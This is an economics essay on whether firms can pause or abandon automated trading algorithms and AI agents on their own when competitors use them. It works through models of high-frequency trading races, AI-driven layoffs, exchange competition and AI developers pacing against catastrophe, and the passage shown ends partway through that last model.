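# Why Firms Cannot Withdraw Automated Agents Alone Once Competitors Deploy Them

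## Automated trading and the three meanings of withdrawal

In algorithmic trading, computer programs decide the details of each order to buy or sell shares, bonds, futures or other financial instruments. This is the best-documented case of competing firms handing their decisions to *automated agents*, software that decides and acts for a firm without a person approving each action.

That record bears on the wider claim that once a firm's rivals have delegated their decisions to automated agents, the firm loses so much by switching off its own that it can step back only if they do too. There are decades of evidence to check this claim against, because trading firms have raced each other for speed, crashed, and stopped both by choice and because an exchange made them. Much depends on what "switching off" means, and on whether rivals' agents change a firm's best choice or only its profits.

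### From floors to machines

For most of the twentieth century, people traded face to face on an exchange floor, shouting or signalling prices. From the late 1970s, exchanges introduced electronic systems that matched buyers with sellers, and trading firms then wrote programs to send orders to those systems. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the European Union's markets regulator, describes professional trading without algorithms as an exception today.

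EU law defines algorithmic trading broadly. Trading counts as algorithmic if a computer algorithm determines any one parameter of an order: whether to send it, when, at what price, in what quantity, or how to manage it afterwards. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity does not count, nor does one that only passes orders to an exchange. But ESMA considers trading algorithmic if an algorithm chose the price, even when a trader must approve each order by hand. The legal definition therefore covers some firms that run no automated agent in the sense above.

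High-frequency trading is the fastest form of automated trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* (2014), a briefing for the US Congress, notes that the term has no precise legal definition. The CFA Institute's *High-Frequency Trading* (2019), from a professional body for investment analysts, characterises it by high speed, high turnover and many orders for each completed trade. Here the term means automated trading in which profit depends on reacting within milliseconds or less. The relevant delay, called *latency*, is the time between an event and the arrival of a trader's response at the exchange.

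Firms pay a great deal to shorten this delay. In 2010 Spread Networks finished an 825-mile fibre-optic cable between Chicago and New York at a reported cost of $300 million, according to Chicago Booth Review (2013). The cable cut the round trip for a message from 16 milliseconds to 13. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) cites reports of firms paying up to $300,000 a month for access, and adds that within a few years microwave towers and lasers had made the cable look obsolete.

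### How a market maker earns money, and loses it

Most exchanges run a *limit order book*, a running list of offers to buy and sell. The exchange matches these offers one at a time, taking the best price first and, among equal prices, the earliest arrival.

Suppose a share is worth about $10.01. A *market maker*, a trader who continuously offers both to buy and to sell, has offered to buy 100 shares at $10.00 and to sell 100 at $10.02. A moment later, another firm also offers to sell 100 shares at $10.02. An investor who wants to buy 100 shares immediately gets them from the market maker, because its offer came first. If a second investor then sells the market maker 100 shares at $10.00, it has bought as many shares as it sold and earned the two-cent gap between its prices, called the *spread*, on each share. It makes $2 in total without having to forecast the share's price.

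Now some news makes the share worth $10.10. The market maker sends a message to cancel its outdated offer to sell at $10.02. Nine other firms see the same news and send orders to buy at $10.02. The exchange handles messages one after another, so if all ten firms are equally fast, the cancellation has one chance in ten of getting there first. Nine times in ten, a rival buys 100 shares for eight cents less than each is worth, which is called *sniping*. Sniping costs the market maker $8 each time, or $7.20 on average for each jump of this size.

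If three such pairs of investors trade between one jump and the next, the market maker earns $6 and loses $7.20. To break even, it would have to widen its spread to about 2.3 cents (if the exchange allows fractions of a cent), and ordinary investors would pay the difference.

Nobody in the example had secret information. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) builds on this point to argue that the fault lies in the design of the market. Often the "news" is just a price in another market. The paper compares a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index, traded in Chicago, with a fund in New York that tracks the same index. The two prices move almost perfectly together over minutes or hours, but the correlation almost disappears over a millisecond. So whenever one price moves first, offers in the other market are briefly out of date. Romero recounts that as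 firms became much faster, the median duration of these opportunities fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, yet their median profitability stayed the same.

### Three ways to step back

*Unilateral withdrawal* means that one firm pauses, slows or removes its agents while its competitors keep theirs. A *coordinated halt* binds all competitors at once, usually because an exchange or a regulator imposes it. Either can mean pausing in an emergency, giving up a competitive edge, or permanently returning the work to people. These differ so much in cost that a firm may find one easy and another ruinous.

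An emergency pause lasts from seconds to days. When a firm sees its software malfunctioning, or prices it cannot explain, it uses a *kill switch*, a control that immediately cancels its open orders and blocks new ones. During the pause, the firm forgoes income, and any shares it already holds keep gaining or losing value with no program to manage them. Most of that cost ends when it restarts. Regulators expect firms to be able to pause alone. For example, ESMA wants a firm that rents its algorithms from a supplier to have a contract that lets it suspend trading without the supplier's consent.

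Regulators have often had the opposite worry, that algorithmic traders can withdraw too easily. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright lists, among the concerns behind the EU's rules, that these traders can withdraw liquidity (their readiness to trade with others) at any time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) found that algorithmic trading had improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, but that some types may make periods of stress worse. A firm may lose little money by pausing, yet make trading expensive for everyone still in the market. The evidence on pauses comes mostly from crash reports and exchange rules, which can be precise about pauses lasting minutes but contain little evidence about a firm that wants to stay out for a year.

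A firm can also withdraw by giving up its edge, which means keeping its programs but no longer paying to be among the fastest. It can do this just by not upgrading. A firm that could react in 50 milliseconds was fast enough for the median opportunity in 2005 but, with the same equipment, far too slow by 2011. The cost continues for as long as rivals stay ahead, and it depends on the gap between them. Suppose one market maker in the example becomes slower than the other nine firms. Snipers now always beat its cancellation, so it needs a spread of about 2.6 cents to break even, while a fast competitor still needs only 2.3. The exchange fills the best price first, so investors' orders go to the fast firm. If all ten had slowed down equally, each would have kept its one-in-ten chance of being first, and none would have lost business to another. In theory, the claim about competitors looks most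 convincing here. Researchers can test it with trading records, especially those from before and after an exchange slowed many traders at once.

Returning the work to people permanently is the most drastic step and the one with the least evidence. A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a signal, so a human market maker in the example would always be the slow firm. It would have to leave that line of business or find customers for whom milliseconds matter little, such as investors who plan to hold a share for years. It would also have to pay wages, and rebuild skills if the old traders have left. A halfway version has a person approve every order. The system would then no longer be an automated agent as defined above, though it would still count as algorithmic trading under EU law.

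These rebuilding costs can produce *lock-in*, where reversing a past choice costs more than keeping it, even if the firm regrets the choice. Lock-in does not require competitors. A monopolist that had dismissed its traders would also find it expensive to bring them back, so lock-in is weak evidence that rivals are keeping a firm from withdrawing its agents. Firms that never automated are also an imperfect guide to the effect of competition, since they may have survived by choosing markets where people could still compete.

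### When a rival's choice changes one's own

An *externality* is a cost or benefit to others that the party causing it does not take into account. Biais, Foucault and Moinas (2012), in *Equilibrium High Frequency Trading*, find one in the race for trading speed. Each additional fast trader makes it more likely that the person on the other side of a trade has better information, which worsens prices for everyone else, fast or slow. Firms ignore that harm when deciding whether to buy speed, so the industry can end up buying too much of it.

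An externality alone does not settle whether a firm can withdraw. Take two identical firms, each choosing between people and agents, with invented profits for one of them:

| The firm's own choice | Game A: rival uses people | Game A: rival uses agents | Game B: rival uses people | Game B: rival uses agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Agents | 12 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

Game A is a *prisoner's dilemma*. A firm earns 2 more by deploying agents whether its rival uses people or agents, so deploying them is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever rivals do. Both firms deploy agents and earn 6 each, although they would earn 10 each if both used people.

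In Game A, the rival's move to agents lowers the firm's payoff by 6 but does not affect its decision. The firm would deploy agents even if the rival used only people, and it would keep them if the rival gave its own up. A manager in this game who says "we cannot stop because our competitors have these systems" is describing a real loss but giving the wrong reason for the firm's choice.

In Game B the reason is correct. A firm that uses agents loses 1 if its rival relies on people and gains 2 if its rival has deployed agents. Agents are then a *strategic complement*, meaning that they become more attractive to one firm as more of its rivals adopt them. Two outcomes are stable, one in which both firms use people and one in which both use agents, and firms in the worse one would prefer to leave it together. Strictly, "once competitors deploy" is accurate only in something like Game B. In a mixed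 case, a firm gains from using agents whatever its rival does, but gains more after the rival has deployed them. The rival's deployment then increases the firm's loss from withdrawing alone without changing what the firm chooses.

How firms could withdraw depends on which game they are in. In Game B, a credible announcement might be enough, because once both firms have gone back to people, neither gains by returning to agents. In Game A, each firm would sign an agreement to stop and then profit by breaking it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that replacing workers with AI belongs with Game A. In their model, each firm keeps all of its savings from automating, while other firms bear most of the loss when its former workers spend less. With enough competitors, excessive automation is a strictly dominant strategy. They distinguish this from a coordination failure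 that communication could resolve, and conclude that no voluntary agreement would enforce itself.

In theory, speed can become either less or more attractive relative to staying slow as more firms acquire it, and only evidence can show which happens in a given market. It becomes less attractive, making it what economists call a strategic substitute, where fast traders mostly reduce one another's profits. Where fast traders drive slow ones out, the advantage of being fast grows with their number, and Biais and colleagues show that a market with no fast traders and a market with only fast traders can both be stable. A later version of their paper, *Equilibrium Fast Trading* (Biais, Foucault and Moinas, 2013), describes waves of investment in which institutions buy speed "just to keep up with the others".

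The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* explains that when the same players meet repeatedly, each can induce cooperation by rewarding or punishing what the other did before. Trading firms do meet every day. But a firm can't punish cheating it doesn't notice, and Biais and colleagues point out that fast orders are hard to identify, because a fast trader can disguise them by sending them through a broker.

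### How an AI agent differs from a trading algorithm

An *AI agent* is an automated agent that is built on a general AI model and can plan and use tools across many kinds of task. Definitions differ in their details. *ASTELD* (2026), a scheme for classifying such systems, requires a large language model in control, memory that lasts between sessions, multi-step planning, use of outside tools, and freedom to act without human approval of each step. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 widely used products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for autonomy, complex goals, direct effects on the outside world, and generality, meaning that the system can handle vague instructions and adapt to new tasks.

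These systems differ from trading software most clearly in their generality. An algorithm in ESMA's sense determines parameters of a trading order, and a firm may tie it to particular instruments or exchanges. ESMA regards fresh testing as good practice before the algorithm is used on a new one. A general agent routinely takes on new kinds of work. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, give the example of an instruction to make $1 million on a retail website, which an agent would have to turn into its own plan, dealing with suppliers and customers. Pausing such an agent could leave unfinished business with dozens of other parties, whereas pausing a trading program leaves the firm with some shares to manage.

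AI agents also have no common venue. Every order in a limit order book reaches one exchange, which knows the member firm behind it and can stop all trading in a share at once. AI agents work across websites, email and companies' internal systems, and Hadfield and Koh observe that the means of identifying and registering them are still missing. The closest thing to a common venue may be the supply of models, since nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues examined ran on three model families, GPT, Claude and Gemini. A supplier can cut off access to its own models, but it has no order book showing which of its customers compete with one another.

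## Models of why a firm keeps its agents running

Economists have modelled the race for trading speed and the replacement of workers by AI. From each of three models, one can work out what a firm loses by stopping alone. As its rivals adopt the technology, that loss shrinks in one model, can grow in another, and stays the same in the third.

### A prize that competition does not remove

Budish and colleagues start with a market where everybody sees the same public signal at the same moment. The signal gives the exact value of a share, and a trader can always sell the share at that value for free. Under these conditions, competition between market makers would normally push the spread, and with it the cost of trading, to zero.

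The bid-ask spread stays above zero because of sniping, in which a firm trades against an outdated quote before its owner can cancel it. Even if every firm reacts to a jump in the signal at the same instant, the exchange has to process one message first, and the firm that sent it takes the whole gain.

A fast firm can make money from these jumps in two ways. It can quote prices as a market maker, or it can snipe the firm that does. Take N equally fast firms and write h for half the spread, which is what a market maker earns on each share that an investor trades. Write G for the gain from sniping one share, which is the size of the jump minus h. Between one jump and the next, for each share on offer:

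- the market maker earns (number of investor trades) × h − G × (N − 1)/N
- each sniper earns G/N

The fraction (N − 1)/N is the market maker's chance of losing the race. If sniping paid better than quoting, the market maker would switch to sniping. If quoting paid better, a sniper would offer a slightly narrower spread and take over the job. So in equilibrium the two incomes are equal, which simplifies to:

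(number of investor trades) × h = G

In the full model, investors arrive at an average rate a, and jumps of random size J arrive at an average rate b. The condition then becomes a·h = b·Pr(J > h)·E[J − h | J > h]. The right-hand side is the average rate of jumps big enough to be worth sniping, times the average gain from sniping one.

In the earlier example of the $10.01 share, six investors trade between jumps and each jump is 9 cents. The condition becomes 6h = 9 − h, so h is about 1.29 cents and the spread is about 2.6 cents. This is wider than the 2.3 cents at which the fast market maker broke even, because a firm that only breaks even would do better as a sniper. Sniping 100 shares brings in $7.71. With ten firms, each earns a tenth of that, or 77 cents per jump, in either role.

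N no longer appears in the condition, so extra competitors leave the spread unchanged and divide the same $7.71 into smaller shares. Firms keep entering until a share just covers the cost of being fast. If speed costs each firm 77 cents per jump, ten firms enter and spend the whole prize on cables, antennas and engineers. Investors pay for this through the spread. This would explain why the median profit per opportunity held steady from 2005 to 2011 while firms raced to be faster. Budish and colleagues claim that spreads are wider than necessary, not that they are wider than before electronic trading.

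The threat of sniping also discourages market makers from offering many shares. Doubling an offer from 100 shares to 200 doubles the loss when a sniper arrives, since the sniper takes the whole offer. But it less than doubles the income, because few investors want 200 shares.

In the model, a firm that stops paying for speed is worse off only if it has already paid for its equipment or can be fast more cheaply than its rivals. This only partly supports the industry observers who remarked, when Spread Networks laid its cable, that anyone trading in both cities "has to be on this line, or they're dead". A slow firm never wins a race, so it earns nothing from sniping. If it quotes the equilibrium spread of 2.6 cents, it loses to snipers the $7.71 it collects from investors. Its fast rivals also earn nothing once they have paid for their speed, so a firm that quits just before its next upgrade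 saves the same 77 cents per jump that it gives up.

If all ten firms could commit to staying equally slow, each would save the cost of speed without losing its share of the prize. Budish and colleagues describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma because each firm would profit by breaking that commitment. In the example, a firm that was fast while the other nine stayed slow would win every race and earn $7.71 per jump instead of 77 cents, a gain of $6.94 before costs. If the other nine were already fast, joining them would add only 77 cents per jump.

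Rivals' speed does hurt a slow firm, which loses its 77 cents as soon as one rival becomes faster. But a firm gains the most from being fast when no other firm is, so a manager who bought access to the cable "because competitors have it" had less reason to buy it than if competitors had lacked it.

They propose changing how the exchange matches orders. A *frequent batch auction* collects orders over a short interval and matches them together at one price, so firms that react to the same news have to compete on price. With one-second batches, a lead of one millisecond is worth a thousandth of what it is worth under continuous trading.

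### When other traders' speed makes slowness expensive

In *Equilibrium Fast Trading*, Biais and colleagues model institutions that have their own reasons to trade, such as a pension fund that needs cash. Speed helps an institution find a good price when many exchanges trade the same share, and get news before other traders do. The second advantage harms other traders, because market makers widen the spread for everyone to cover their losses to institutions that trade on early news.

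A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this affects a firm's decision. Every trader needs to buy or sell one share, which is worth 10 cents to it. News also moves the share's value up or down by 10 cents, and only fast traders see it in time. A slow trader always trades, and on average gains 10 cents minus half the spread. A fast trader trades only when the news favours the trade it needs, which happens half the time, and then gains 20 cents minus half the spread. The rest of the time, the news would cancel the benefit of trading. Market makers profit from slow traders, lose to fast ones, and set the spread so that they break even.

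| Share of traders that are fast | Half the spread (cents) | Slow trader earns | Fast trader earns, before paying for speed | Advantage of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Half | 3.3 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| All | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

As more traders become fast, everyone's income falls, but a slow trader's falls further because it pays the wider spread every time, while a fast trader pays it only half the time. If speed costs 3 cents per trading opportunity, no trader buys it when all the others are slow. Once more than three-quarters of traders are fast, the rest buy it too, and each ends up with 2 cents after costs. A firm that then gives up speed on its own earns nothing. If all of them gave it up together, each would earn 10 cents and none would want to go back. In this case, which is Game B from the first section, rivals' adoption does keep a firm from stopping.

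Changing one assumption reverses the pattern. If slow traders find a usable price only one time in four, speed matters mostly for finding trades. A fast trader's advantage then falls from 7.5 cents when nobody else is fast to 5 cents when everybody is. If speed costs 6 cents, the market settles with about 43% of traders fast. Fast and slow traders then earn the same after costs, so one firm could slow down without losing money.

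Biais and colleagues recommend curbing overinvestment in speed with a tax rather than a complete ban, which would also eliminate the benefit of finding trades more easily.

### Automation that pays whatever rivals do

*The AI Layoff Trap*, by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, models firms in any industry that replace workers with AI. N identical firms each have L tasks. A worker does a task for a wage w and AI does it for a cost c, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their lost income from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's products. Each automated task therefore costs the industry ℓ = λ(1 − η)w in sales, and the N firms share this loss equally.

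If firm i automates a fraction α_i of its tasks and the average across all firms is ᾱ, its profit is

π_i = Π₀ + L(sα_i − ℓᾱ − ½kα_i²)

Here Π₀ is the firm's profit if nobody automates, and k measures how quickly automation gets harder as the firm moves from easy tasks to difficult ones. Automating a little more saves the firm s per task but costs it kα_i in extra difficulty and ℓ/N in lost sales, its share of the total loss ℓ. The firm stops when the saving equals these costs, at α = (s − ℓ/N)/k. Firms that decided jointly would count all of ℓ and stop at (s − ℓ)/k. The gap between the two rates is ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, which widens as the number of firms grows.

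If the wage is 1 and AI costs 0.3, then s = 0.7. If displaced workers recover 30% of their income and workers spend half their income on the industry's products, then ℓ = 0.35. With k = 1 and ten firms, each firm automates 66.5% of its tasks, while the joint optimum is 35%. The table shows one firm's profit per original worker, in units of the wage, compared with its profit if no firm automated.

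| The firm automates | Its nine rivals automate nothing | Its nine rivals automate 35% | Its nine rivals automate 66.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | −0.11 | −0.21 |
| 35% | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.04 |
| 66.5% | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

If a firm returns to zero alone while its rivals stay at 66.5%, its profit falls from 0.01 to −0.21, a loss of about 0.22 wages per worker. The top and bottom rows differ by 0.22 in every column, so the firm would lose the same amount at every level of rival deployment shown. As in Game A, rivals' deployment lowers the firm's profit but does not keep it from withdrawing.

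The loss from full withdrawal, (s − ℓ/N)²/2k per worker, depends on how many rivals a firm has but not on what they do. A monopolist would automate 35% of its tasks and lose only 0.06 per worker by going back to zero, because it already bears all of the lost sales. One of the ten firms could cut back alone from 66.5% to 35% and lose about 0.05 per worker, less than a quarter of what it would lose by giving up automation completely.

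Rivals' choices could still trap a firm in this model if it is willing to give up some profit to keep its staff. Suppose each firm would earn 0.15 wages per worker if nobody automated. The firm can afford to keep its staff while its rivals use people too. After they automate 66.5% of their tasks, it loses about 0.06 wages per worker, while a firm that automates with them earns 0.16. Automating was always the most profitable option, but now it may be the only one the firm can survive. The claim about competitors would therefore be right for a firm that has thin margins and is willing to sacrifice profit for its staff, even though the claim is wrong about profit in this model.

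Side by side, the models differ in how much a firm gives up by being slow or relying on people:

| Model | If no rival has adopted | If all rivals have adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Budish and colleagues, ten firms (per jump, before the cost of speed) | $6.94 | $0.77 |
| Example based on Biais and colleagues, where speed brings only news (before the cost of speed) | 0 cents | 5 cents |
| Same example, where slow traders miss most trades | 7.5 cents | 5 cents |
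| Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, ten firms (per worker) | 0.22 wages | 0.22 wages |

Only the second row matches the claim that competitors' agents make it too costly for a firm to switch off its own. The other rows describe firms that would have adopted the technology even if their competitors had not.

### Agreements and taxes

Each of the ten firms would earn 0.06 if they all stopped at automating 35% of their work, but only 0.01 at 66.5%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas give four reasons why the firms can't just agree to stop at 35%. A firm that breaks the agreement while the others keep it earns 0.11. The harm is spread over so many firms that any two have little to bargain about. Rivals can't see how much of its work a firm has automated. Automation is also hard to undo, so punishing a cheat later doesn't restore what the others have lost.

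The model also covers the case where only M of the N firms join. The members would choose a rate of (s − Mℓ/N)/k, which equals the joint optimum only when every firm has joined. With five members out of ten, that rate is 52.5%. Each member's profit rises from 0.012 to 0.021, but each of the five firms outside earns 0.036. A member that secretly returned to 66.5% would earn 0.031.

These figures suggest that a firm can step back even if some of its competitors don't. If the agreement is binding, five firms are enough for every member to gain, and by the same formula two would be enough for a tiny gain. The obstacle in this model is that the firms have no way to enforce such an agreement.

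The dilemma is starker if automation gets no harder as it spreads (k = 0) and each automated task saves less in costs (s = 0.7) than it destroys in sales (ℓ = 0.8). A monopolist would then automate nothing, but ten firms would automate everything because each loses only 0.08 in sales from each task it automates. All ten would end up 0.1 per worker worse off than if none had automated. With fewer firms and high enough entry costs, the model also has an equilibrium in which no firm automates, because one more entrant would trigger full automation and make its own entry unprofitable.

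Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the damage a firm does to its rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/N). In the worked example, the tax is 0.315 wages per task. It cuts the firm's saving from 0.7 to 0.385, and the firm stops automating at 35% without having to trust anyone. Firms would get the full gain from cooperating only if the government returned the revenue to them as a lump sum. If the government kept it, each firm's profit would be about 0.05 below the level with no automation, and also lower than without the tax, so firms might well resist the tax. A country that acts alone could also drive automation abroad, so governments may face a version of the firms' problem. The two economists suggest international coordination or border charges in response.

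Other policies reduce automation less in the model because they leave a firm's decision about whether to automate the next task mostly unchanged. A tax on profits takes the same fraction at every level of automation, so the most profitable level stays the same. A universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone regardless of work, raises sales by the same amount however much a firm automates. Giving workers a stake in the firm helps a little, since they spend some of the profits on the industry's products. But in the worked example, even giving them all the profits would reduce automation only from 66.5% to 63.6%.

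Retraining is more powerful because it raises η, the share of lost income that workers recover. At η = 1 the gap disappears, and above 1 firms automate too little. The tax is therefore the only complete remedy, but only if displaced workers end up poorer, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think likely based on past layoffs. Their March 2026 abstract states that "only" such a tax can work. A later wording, reproduced in Unpopular Front's *Marx, Keynes, and AI*, drops the "only" and limits the model to "a transitioning economy".

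### Objections to the layoff model

In *Economists Just Proved UBI Can't Stop AI Layoffs*, the basic-income campaigner Scott Santens objects that the paper defines basic income as a constant and then finds that a constant changes nothing. He argues that a guaranteed income would raise η by letting people retrain, start businesses or hold out for a better job, and the paper itself treats a higher η as a remedy. The paper partly answers this with a caveat that its result "should not be read as a verdict on all UBI designs".

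Santens's logic is right, but whether basic income raises η enough to matter is an empirical question. His evidence is Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982 with no measured effect on overall employment. This suggests that people would keep working, but it is little evidence of how fast someone recovers after losing a job to AI.

If he is right, basic income would narrow the gap between how much firms automate and the joint optimum, mainly by making more automation worthwhile. In the worked example, raising η from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers ℓ to 0.2. Firms then automate slightly more, 68%, while the joint optimum rises from 35% to 50%. This should suit Scott Santens, who wants automation to go as fast as is safe, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped a basic income would make firms automate less.

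Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, argue that AI may replace workers or make them more productive, and that a policy that bets on either outcome is too fragile. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formula can handle both cases because it can produce a subsidy as well as a tax. If displaced workers recovered 120% of their old income, the correct charge in the example would be −0.09 wages per task, a small payment to firms for automating. But a government still has to know which case it is in, which seems to me a serious problem for a tax meant to act before the damage is visible.

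Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking for profits that fall at the same time as mass layoffs. Ordinary models of competition predict instead that a cost-saving technology raises profits. They acknowledge that displacement has not reached the scale this test would need, and that the effect could stay too small to detect if workers find new jobs quickly.

The model also treats ℓ, the sales lost per automated task, as fixed. The Jackpot's *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* describes a model with a similar mechanism, in which automation moves income from workers, who spend most of it, to owners of capital, who spend less. That model has a slump because policymakers fail to react. If a central bank or government replaced the lost spending as it disappeared, ℓ would approach zero and firms would no longer harm one another by automating. The support would have to grow as automation displaced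 more workers, so a fixed stimulus would fail for the same reason that a fixed basic income does.

The cost of AI may not be fixed either. GeekWire's *The AI white-collar displacement debate* reports an argument from economists at the trading firm Citadel Securities that a rush to automate would push up the price of computing power until people became cheaper for some tasks. If the cost of AI settled at 0.5 in the worked example, firms would automate 46.5% of their tasks and the joint optimum would be 15%. Higher computing costs would slow automation but not close the gap between what firms do and what is jointly best. They would also halve the loss to a firm that stopped alone, from 0.22 wages per worker to 0.11, so rivals' deployment would have made withdrawal easier.

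Unpopular Front reads the paper as a restatement of Marx's idea that competition coerces firms. It argues that a tax is too mild a response and recommends that society coordinate investment directly. It also cites the economist James Crotty, who held that firms make investments they doubt will pay because they fear what happens if a rival invests first. The firm in the baseline model has no such fear. It would automate even if every other firm in its industry had given up AI, whereas Crotty's firm would presumably invest less if its rivals did.

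One extension of the model comes closer to Crotty. If AI also produces more per task than a worker does, a firm that automates takes market share from its rivals. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, because the gains in market share cancel out when every firm expands equally. Better AI widens the gap, and the basic tax is then too low to close it. But in an industry with many competitors, a firm gains less market share from further automation once all the firms have expanded, so this extension does not clearly make rivals' adoption a stronger reason to automate.

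The model also assumes that firms are identical. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas regard their simplifying assumptions as conservative, meaning that the real problem is probably larger. That may be true of the total damage, but it does not establish whether a particular firm can stop. If automation becomes difficult twice as fast for one firm (k = 2), that firm loses 0.11 wages per worker by withdrawing, half as much as the others. If AI saves it only 0.2 wages per task, it loses about 0.01. A few firms may therefore be able to withdraw alone at little cost even in an industry where most cannot, and their success would not show that the rest could follow.

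The single-period assumption probably matters most. The loss of 0.22 wages per worker is calculated as if the firm recovered the cost of installing AI when it returned to people, but in practice it has already spent that money. If it can recover none of it, the loss from withdrawal doubles to 0.44, before any spending on recruitment and training. The extra loss is due to lock-in and does not depend on rivals.

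Because the model has only one period, firms also cannot reward restraint or punish a rival that resumes automating. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas doubt that repetition would help, because cheating is hard to detect and a firm loses market share while it waits. They do not derive this argument from a model in which firms interact more than once.

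## Models of when restraint can hold

In two further models, competitors can observe and respond to one another over time. In one, stock exchanges decide whether to keep selling speed. In the other, two AI developers who fear the same disaster decide how fast to advance. Restraint can last in both models, but the exchanges' form of restraint keeps the speed race going.

### Why exchanges keep selling speed

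Frequent batch auctions would end sniping, so an exchange that offered them ought to attract business. In *A Theory of Stock Exchange Competition and Innovation*, Budish, Lee and Shim (2024) ask why the large exchanges have not tried them, and begin their answer with how an exchange earns its money.

US rules let every exchange trade every listed stock, and forbid exchanges from filling an order at a worse price than the best one available elsewhere. Investors can therefore treat all the exchanges as a single market and trade wherever it is cheapest. This pushes trading fees almost to zero. In 2015 they averaged $0.0001 per share for each side of a trade.

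Exchanges earn far more from selling speed. They sell *co-location*, the right to keep computers next to the exchange's own, and data feeds that are faster than the public ones. Only Nasdaq can sell a place beside Nasdaq's machines, and that place doesn't help traders in a race on the New York Stock Exchange, so rivals can't undercut the price. Budish and colleagues estimate that the three main US exchange groups earned between $675 million and $790 million from speed in 2015, and project $1.3 billion to $1.5 billion for 2022.

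In the earlier example, ten fast firms compete for a sniping prize of $7.71 per jump. Suppose three exchanges share the trading equally. In the model, they can collect only about $1.29 of the prize in speed fees, or 43 cents each, because a trading firm that found the fees too high could buy speed on just one exchange, quote a narrower spread there and draw the trading to it.

If one exchange adopts batch auctions, its market makers no longer need a wide spread to cover their losses to snipers. The exchange can charge a fee that takes most of the saving and still be the cheapest place to trade. Because everybody already searches every exchange, all the trading moves there at once. The exchange avoids the problem that often makes new marketplaces fail, which is that buyers won't come without sellers and sellers won't come without buyers. That exchange earns more than $6.94 per jump, and the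 others earn nothing.

Once a second exchange copies it, the two are identical, so competition drives their fees back to zero. They also can't charge much for speed, because a tiny head start no longer gives an advantage.

| The exchange's own choice | Every rival keeps continuous trading | At least one rival uses batch auctions |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous trading | up to $0.43 | $0 |
| Batch auctions | more than $6.94 | $0 |

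If the exchanges chose only once, switching could never hurt an exchange and might earn it a lot. But they would all earn less if they all switched, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.

In practice, exchanges can reconsider every few months. Budish and colleagues show that continuous trading can then survive if every exchange keeps it but threatens to switch permanently once any other does. An exchange tempted to switch first must weigh a short period as the only innovator against the permanent loss of its speed income. In the example, 43 cents is about 6% of $6.94. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the first 16 months account for about 6% of the value of a permanent income. Holding back therefore makes sense only if rivals could copy the new design within about 16 months.

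This kind of restraint is unusually easy to police, because an exchange must file publicly with the regulator to change its matching rules. It also harms investors, who keep paying for the race, and the theory of repeated games does not favour agreements that benefit outsiders.

The result establishes that exchanges could sustain the old design in this way, but it does not establish that they do. Exchanges that were merely cautious would have behaved the same way. The theory predicts that the exchange with the least income from speed has the least to lose by going first. This is consistent with the fact that the only incumbent to propose a design that dealt fully with sniping was the small Chicago Stock Exchange, in 2017. Larger exchanges opposed the plan, and the group that owns the New York Stock Exchange bought the smaller exchange and withdrew the proposal in 2018.

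A regulator could order every exchange to use batch auctions. Budish and colleagues think a "push" might be enough, meaning any policy that makes one exchange want to go first. They suggest temporarily barring other exchanges from copying the first, as US drug regulators do for some medicines that can't be patented, and roughly calculate that the ban would need to last one to two years. Another option is to make entry cheaper for new exchanges, which have no speed income to protect. IEX, a recent entrant, reportedly raised over $100 million before it won approval. Once one exchange had switched, competition would lead the others to follow, but this depends heavily on the US rules that make searching easy. Where traders can't readily reach every exchange, the first one to switch might attract nobody.

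Investors could in principle pay for such an exchange themselves. In the conference talk *Viewpoint*, Budish (2023) estimates that sniping costs roughly 0.005% of the value traded, too little for an ordinary investor to worry about. Across the world's stock markets, it adds up to about $5 billion a year, and the few firms that collect most of this money have good reason to defend the present system.

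For a trading firm that wants the race to end, this model is more hopeful than the ones in the previous section, because a single exchange could end the race for every firm by removing the reward for being first. The firm can't end it by slowing down, and would struggle to get its rivals to agree.

### Two developers and one disaster

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) address that year's calls to "pace" AI development, which means slowing it so that safety work can keep up. They ask when two profit-seeking firms would do this without a government making them.

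Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Its capability is the total of its past progress. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, somewhere between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. While the more capable firm is ahead of safety, a disaster may strike, and the risk either stays the same or rises as the distance grows. A disaster ends both firms' profits for ever. Until then, firm i with capability A_i and a rival at A_j earns profit at the rate

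exp(αA_i − βA_j), with α > β > 0

so its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it. Pacing means moving at speed g, level with safety, where there is no risk.

The simplest case has a constant risk λ whenever the leader is ahead of safety. Let both firms start level with safety and discount future profits at rate r. As a multiple of current annual profit, the future is worth:

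- 1/(r − g(α − β)) to each firm if both pace
- 1/(r + λ − (α − β)) to each firm if both race

Pacing is worth more if λ is above (1 − g)(α − β).

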